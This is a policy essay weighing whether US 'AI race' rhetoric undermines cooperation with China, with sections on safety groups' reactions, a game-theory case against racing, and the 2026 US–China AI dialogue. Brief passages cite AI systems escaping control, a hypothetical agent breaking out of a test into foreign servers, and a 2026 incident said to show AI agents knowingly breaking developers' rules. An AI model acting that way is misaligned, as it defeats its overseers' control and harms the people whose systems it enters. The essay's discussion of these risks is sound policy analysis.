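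China has kept making such offers. At the same conference in July 2026, it released a plan for cooperation on data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). It also released a separate plan on ethics and risk management, which CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* covers.

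Kratsios, the president's science adviser, cited the 2025 plan's ninth point as proof that China wants the public sector to lead in AI while America trusts private companies. But that point is about governments using AI in hospitals, schools and transport, which the White House also wants American agencies to do more of. Mowshowitz observed that the real disagreement is over the rest of the point, which calls for regular safety assessments, respect for intellectual property and strict protection of privacy.

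### How safety groups responded

Few AI safety organizations attacked the rhetoric when the plan came out, though one would expect them to have done so if it does as much harm as critics say. Lawfare reported that the safety community "generally applauded" the plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* explains that expectations had been "rock bottom" after months of hostile speeches, so any attention to risk came as a relief.

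Most of the organizations welcomed the evaluation and security measures and did not criticize the race framing. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* reports that Brad Carson, president of the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the sections on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response. He objected to the plan's pressure on states that regulate AI, but he appealed to the goal of American leadership, which he said depends on public trust and therefore on safeguards. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the testing of frontier models first among the items that pleased the institute. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer he was "pretty happy" with a lot of the plan.

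The Future of Life Institute was less satisfied with the plan. In March, its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) had asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and an off-switch on all advanced AI. These requests came under a heading tailored to this White House, about protecting the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI. The plan included neither. Michael Kleinman of the institute told Transformer that parts of the plan were a step in the right direction, but that it was a "missed opportunity" to talk about loss of control. He objected to that omission and did not mention the race.

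*AI Safety Newsletter #60*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, lists eight policies that would advance safety and calls them "a great step in the right direction". But it criticizes the plan for promoting a "zero-sum race narrative". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio had written that the benefits of AI are "ours to seize, or to lose". The newsletter replies that electricity and the internet benefited people far beyond the countries that developed them, so Americans could gain from AI without dominating it. It accepts that there are reasons to worry about China dominating AI development, and asks Washington to manage the race as well as speed it up.

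Only a few months earlier, its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had used much the same language as the White House. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* warned that America had "a narrow window" to shape global norms and "stay ahead in the race". The recommendations drew on a strategy paper that the centre's founder, Dan Hendrycks, had written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both of whom had spent years warning Washington about Chinese AI. The Action Fund may have chosen words that the administration would listen to. If so, even people who doubted the race narrative had to use it to be heard.

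Mowshowitz's first review noted the "Full Racing Mindset" of the plan's opening but deliberately set the rhetoric aside to judge the proposals, which he thought were far better than he had expected. A week later, in *The Week in AI Governance*, he called the same rhetoric "alarmingly (but unsurprisingly) terrible" and worried that officials would take praise for the policies as praise for the whole approach. He had some reason to worry, because the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected endorsements, including one from Anthropic that had singled out safety testing among the plan's merits.

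Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment comes closest to attacking the framing alone. He described three contests happening at once: American politicians want the prestige of winning, Chinese leaders want economic strength and influence, and the AGI companies are racing to build something they do not yet know how to control. He was most scared that decision-makers "think they're playing the same game, but they're not".

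Harsher reactions came from outside the safety field. Iyer (2025) collected statements from civil-liberties, consumer and environmental groups in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Most objected to the treatment of state laws, to corporate power or to pollution, and hardly anyone mentioned relations with China. The claim that the plan's rhetoric would harm international cooperation was therefore a minority view in July 2025, even among the plan's critics.

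### Partners as customers

According to the critique, the rhetoric harms cooperation in two ways. One is through its effect on America's allies, and Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes the fullest argument for this. It argues that the plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either America or China will supply. It sees plenty of coercion for China but very few incentives for allies, who would become dependent on American technology much as offices came to depend on Microsoft. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* similarly finds that the plan mostly describes partners as potential customers or as "obstacles to be brought into compliance", though it welcomes the aim of countering China in governance bodies.

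The plan's text mostly supports this reading. It calls for allies to buy American AI and copy US controls, with penalties if they don't, though it also calls for working with them to develop new controls. It is much less certain that the approach will drive allies away. Chatham House published its comment six days after the plan, too early to observe any effect. Chatham House notes that the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil had moved to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, but those moves came before the plan and were aimed at China as well as America. It also expects many countries to give in. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while the EU's planned gigafactories and France's own projects together might supply 2%.

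The evidence also concerns policy more than rhetoric. Threatening allies with tariffs would still treat them as customers, however gentle the language. Mowshowitz says that nothing in the policy proposals makes future cooperation harder and that the rhetoric is "a completely different story". He is probably too generous to the proposals, because an ally under threat of tariffs has less reason to trust American leadership on safety, and the plan prefers agreements among selected countries to reliance on multilateral treaty bodies. But one measure could make cooperation easier. The White House wants to explore chips that can verify their location, to catch smugglers, and similar features might one day help countries check each other's compliance with an agreement.

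Defenders answer that exports and standards are a form of alliance. The White House speaks of turning America's lead into "an enduring global alliance". A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, likens the effort to shape international standards to Cold War diplomacy, "only this time, with models and silicon". The comparison has some force, because many of America's Cold War allies were both customers and partners. They bought American weapons and restricted their own exports to the Soviet bloc. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American AI would have a stake in its safety. The export deals must also meet US-approved security requirements, so Washington could use them to spread good practice.

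But those allies also got a promise of defence in return for their dependence. The plan contains no comparable promise, and an American company could raise its prices or withdraw a model whenever it liked. The case for the plan is weaker still on the dangers that matter most to the critics. An alliance can set safety rules only for its members, so it can't stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of a powerful system unless China agrees to rules as well, and the plan presents China only as a rival to defeat. The Center for AI Safety also worries that the exports could put dangerous capabilities within reach of malicious actors if the buyers have poor security.

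Both the White House and Chatham House may overestimate how much the technology would tie down the countries that adopt it. Mowshowitz points out that almost any model can run on almost any advanced chip, and that users can switch with about an hour's notice. He also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, while China legally received about a million chips from Nvidia. A country that refused the American package in 2025 could have downloaded a Chinese model, but it would probably have run it on American chips.

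### Advocates of safeguards in China

The rhetoric can also undermine cooperation through its effect on Chinese politics. If Washington announces that it means to dominate, Chinese officials who favour speed can tell cautious colleagues that safeguards would help the Americans win. This would explain the complaint about the phrase "global dominance" that Samm Sacks heard from a Chinese participant in Shanghai.

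Unlike most evidence for the causal claim, the remark is about the wording. The same plan includes tighter export controls on chips and instructions for diplomats to counter China, and the participant could have complained about either. The participant objected to a phrase instead, so at least one observer thought the rhetoric did damage of its own.

In other respects the evidence is weak. It is one person's impression, reported secondhand. A participant at a Chinese conference also has reasons to blame Washington for China's failings when talking to a visiting American. And the participant said the argument had become harder, but did not say it had been lost. Better evidence would be a safety rule that Chinese officials had drafted and then dropped after July 2025, ideally with a record of somebody citing the Action Plan as the reason.

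China's public statements afterwards don't show a retreat from safety. Its governance plan came out only three days later, too soon for the American text to have changed much in it, but the two plans of July 2026 still used the language of cooperation. By that November the party's main theory journal was publishing warnings about systems that escape human control. Chinese advocates of caution had evidently not lost the argument. They might have won it sooner without the American rhetoric, or the rhetoric might have made little difference.

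Mowshowitz also argues that talk of a race the United States must win puts pressure on China to push harder, including towards AGI, while sales of American chips help it to do so. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018, he is reasoning about incentives. Because he treats the rhetoric and the chip sales as part of the same mistake, it is hard to tell how much harm he would expect from the rhetoric alone.

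### Mutually assured deregulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argues that the rhetoric could do harm even if it left foreign governments unmoved, by persuading each country to weaken its own rules. A country that drops its safeguards takes on a lasting danger in return for an advantage that may vanish within a year, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that dismantling oversight makes a country safer and gives it a lasting lead.

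Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI, and both countries test every new model for two months before release. If the United States stops testing, its lead grows to eight months. If China then stops too, the lead returns to six months, but neither country knows whether its new models are safe. Each could still be reluctant to resume testing alone, since that would set it back two months relative to the other.

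The Action Plan fits this picture only in part. The White House tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's regulations when awarding AI funding, as AI companies had wanted. But much of the deregulation concerns permits for data centres and power lines, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. The plan also calls for more federal testing of frontier models than before, although Transformer points out that companies still had no obligation to test.

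The evidence that other countries are following the United States is mixed. Hallam reports that in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape as Europe risked falling behind the United States and China. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Yet in the weeks around the Action Plan's release, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to the EU's code of practice for AI models, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Among the biggest American developers, only Meta refused outright. China was calling for more safety assessment, at least officially.

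Somebody who accepts Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence can also reject Abiri's first step. If a small lead at one moment decides everything, a lead of a few months could be enough, provided it comes at the right time. The benchmark figures don't settle this, because two models can have similar scores while one country has far more computing power to run them. But in the Action Plan, the White House promised dominance through market share and standards, and did not argue that a brief lead could be decisive. Market share and standards take years to build, so a lead of a few months is worth much less in a race for them.

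## The 2026 arguments over racing and the US–China talks

The strongest case for racing is that a country might turn even a short lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AGI would let its owner overpower everyone else, but argue that racing to build it would still be against a country's own interest.

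### What restraint has to be worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model their case as a game between two countries, each of which either races or holds back. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might choose, then change them one at a time. The last column below, derived from their numbers, shows how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes the better choice.

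| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No level is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| The prize is smaller | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No level is enough |
| Cooperation brings more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | More than 1 in 3 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

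Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the value of a mutual race to 1, because rushing increases several separate dangers. They list an AI escaping control, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions ending in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Teaching AI systems to follow human intentions would not be enough to prevent the last four.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research advances along with the models, since researchers need powerful systems to study and can use them as assistants. But if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. More AI labour could make up for the lost time, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to put most of that labour into making models stronger. Testing is also much less useful in a race,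 because finding that a model is unsafe only helps if the developer can stop.

The prize for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a one-step lead may not be enough to dominate anybody. If dominance takes a fifteen-step lead, the leader has to keep that lead while its rival steals models, copies them through their public interfaces or sabotages data centres. A burst of AI self-improvement could create such a lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

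These two changes aren't enough to justify restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row, but this is true only of strict dominance. Both choices now earn 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing still earns 1 and holding back earns 0. A country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race.

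The result depends mainly on the 5. With the 5 in the top row and nothing else changed, holding back is already the better choice for a country that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will hold back too. The other changes only lower that threshold to one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but their conclusion requires mutual restraint to be worth more than racing while the rival holds back.

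They give two reasons for raising it. The first is deterrence, as proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in 2025, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this, because better algorithms would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary and leave less to sabotage, and a strike on the wrong building could start a nuclear war. Most of the extra value therefore has to come from the second reason, cooperation, such as joint safety research, shared rules on testing, and checks that each country is following them.

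Countries get those benefits only from an agreement that works. Two governments that each decide not to race, without agreeing on anything, would get something closer to 3, and at 3 the argument fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the likelihood of an agreement is outside the scope of their paper. They do mention that enforcement could replace some of the optimism. If sanctions cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, even the top row would favour restraint for a country more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too. But they found few concrete proposals for sanctions that strong.

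In every row, racing is also the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to do so. In a footnote they add that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff for a mutual race could fall below 0, and holding back would then be the better choice in the last row whatever the rival did. Much of the disagreement about racing is about this payoff, which depends on how likely a hurried project is to lose control of its AI.

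### Losing, fighting or losing control

In October 2026 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall. The paper drops the matrix and describes three risks for the United States: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war, or the winner might lose control of its AI.

Their account of war is broader than the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, which focuses on a desperate last-minute attack. A race could push governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leave less time to think in a crisis. AI power is also harder to assess than planes or missiles, so two countries could look at the same balance of forces and each expect to win, especially if one had secretly hacked the other. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war.

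Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a preventive war would happen. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That complacency makes a war less likely, but it also makes an accident more likely, because those leaders will take few precautions against losing control of a superintelligence.

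They also object on political grounds to Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety. The plan assumes that the US government would want to do this, and in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Another president might act differently, so this doesn't refute the plan in general, but it is a good reason not to count on the plan now.

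Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls, including the H200 sales, as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. The evidence became more mixed soon afterwards, when the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that China could still buy the H200 under licence but was ordering few.

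Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared for the September summit with Chinese officials, thinks the main danger is instead that another nation will set the standard for AI. That is a fear of losing the diffusion race, which the matrix does not cover, so Bessent could be right about standards while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about AGI. But his conclusion, that American laboratories must stay ahead, applies to the AGI race as well.

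Bessent also has a better argument than the one about standards. He told CNBC in November that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Defenders with stronger models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, which is a benefit even if no country achieves dominance. But a lead over China doesn't protect against an American model that escapes its developer's control, and it increases that risk if the developer keeps the lead by cutting precautions.

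### Sanders, the postponed order and a Cambridge anthology

Two American episodes in 2026 suggest that race framing was affecting decisions at home. In one, Senator Bernie Sanders was attacked for appearing with Chinese scientists. Rendall and colleagues describe bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. This is one of the easiest forms of cooperation, but it becomes harder if American politicians suffer politically for being seen with those experts.

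The attacks may owe more to general suspicion of China than to talk of an AI race. The Justice Department's China Initiative began investigating researchers' links to China in 2018, years before "AI dominance" became policy. Race rhetoric gives people another reason to treat such contact as disloyal, but it's hard to say how many of Sanders's critics would have objected without it.

The other episode is better evidence. In May the US government postponed an order on AI safety and gave the race as a reason. The US can issue such an order without trusting China or inspecting Chinese laboratories, so these usual obstacles can't explain the delay. The delay fits Abiri's account of countries giving up safeguards to stay ahead. But officials could have cited the race because it sounded better than saying that AI companies wanted the delay. The order also concerned domestic policy, so postponing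 it did not by itself block an international agreement.

In June a Cambridge anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, joined other work questioning the arms-race framing, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had criticized at Cambridge eight years earlier. By then the US and Chinese governments were already moving towards talks. Trump had met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and was due to host him in Washington in September.

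### The September summit

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first official exchange on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. At the summit, they agreed on a standing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

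The United States and China used different names for their dialogue on AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which his administration uses for AI in general and not only for systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had adopted the new term. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and China's refers throughout to an "AI Dialogue". The American name therefore does not show that the two governments had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence in the usual sense.

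The agreement set no binding limits on what either country may build, and it left most details of the incident channel to be worked out later. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a company's servers in Shanghai, Washington could use the channel to alert Beijing, but the published terms would not require it to.

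In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short. The two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary listed what was missing and suggested that they define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to.

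Even friendlier governments would struggle to agree on those rules. A country that reports losing control of a model also reveals that it has such a model and that its security failed. That information is more useful to a rival when the competition is closer.

Asked whether the US–China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in its 2025 governance plan.

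### What came out of November

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped that in the next exchange the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go further than anything in the Action Plan. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

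Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved. In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers far more, if both governments understand it the same way.

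China's account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on safety, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account described one.

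Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military promise. This seems too optimistic. If automated weapons react faster than people can, keeping a human involved slows the response. Each military will worry that the other has stopped doing so, and satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that was due by the end of November. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen describes a session of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Its picture caption still described the next round as scheduled for that month. If officials did meet, they had announced no reporting rules or testing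 standards by early December.

### Did the rhetoric limit the talks?

Washington kept talking about winning while it negotiated. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote from a New York Times report published eleven days before the September agreement. China negotiated anyway, so the causal claim in its strongest form, that race rhetoric prevents dialogue, is false.

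Race framing could still limit what the dialogue produces. Nothing the governments announced in 2026 would stop a laboratory in either country from building whatever it likes as fast as it can. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Critics of race framing have rarely had such direct evidence, because here the decision-maker himself cites the race as a reason.

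But Trump's aim of staying ahead limited the agreement, and it is hard to know whether the public language of dominance added anything. A president who wanted to lead but never said so in public would have refused the same guardrails. To show that the words did harm, critics would need evidence that years of such speeches had produced the aim or had made compromise too embarrassing. Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. His government might therefore have refused binding limits even if China had no AI industry.

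The difficulty of verification may also explain why the governments agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but not to limit training. They can do the first three without inspections, but a limit on training would need them, and Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept enough monitoring. Two governments that had never described AI as a race would face the same problem.

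Export controls make verification harder still. Inspectors checking a limit on computing power would have to count China's advanced chips. China has an obvious reason to refuse, because Washington could also use the count to judge how well its controls were working. The controls did not stop the talks, though. The United States tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders hugging at the airport.

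General distrust between the two countries also predates the policy of dominance. The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and it ended without an agreement. By that comparison, the two countries made more progress under Trump, whose rhetoric was more forceful. The comparison is imperfect because Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead of China and had imposed the main chip controls, and because AI had become much more capable by 2026.

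AI had also become more alarming. In the summer of 2026, investigators examined a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break their developers' rules. The September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda cited models that escape control as the reason for reporting rules.

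The November essay in *Qiushi* expressed similar alarm in China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay also supported Beijing's case for global governance, so it was partly diplomacy. It still matters to the argument about racing, because if both governments came to believe that a race could end in extinction, each would have a reason to hold back even if it did not trust the other.

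Alarm explains the timing of the talks better than rhetoric does, because the incidents were new, while the rhetoric had changed little between the Action Plan and the summit. But talk of winning could still have limited what the governments agreed to, even as fear of accidents led them to negotiate. The result would have looked much like the modest agreements of 2026.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A proposed deadline for reporting serious AI incidents would be a useful test of the critique, because it would not slow any laboratory or require inspectors. If the United States refused even that and cited its lead in AI as the reason, the difficulty of verification could not explain the refusal.
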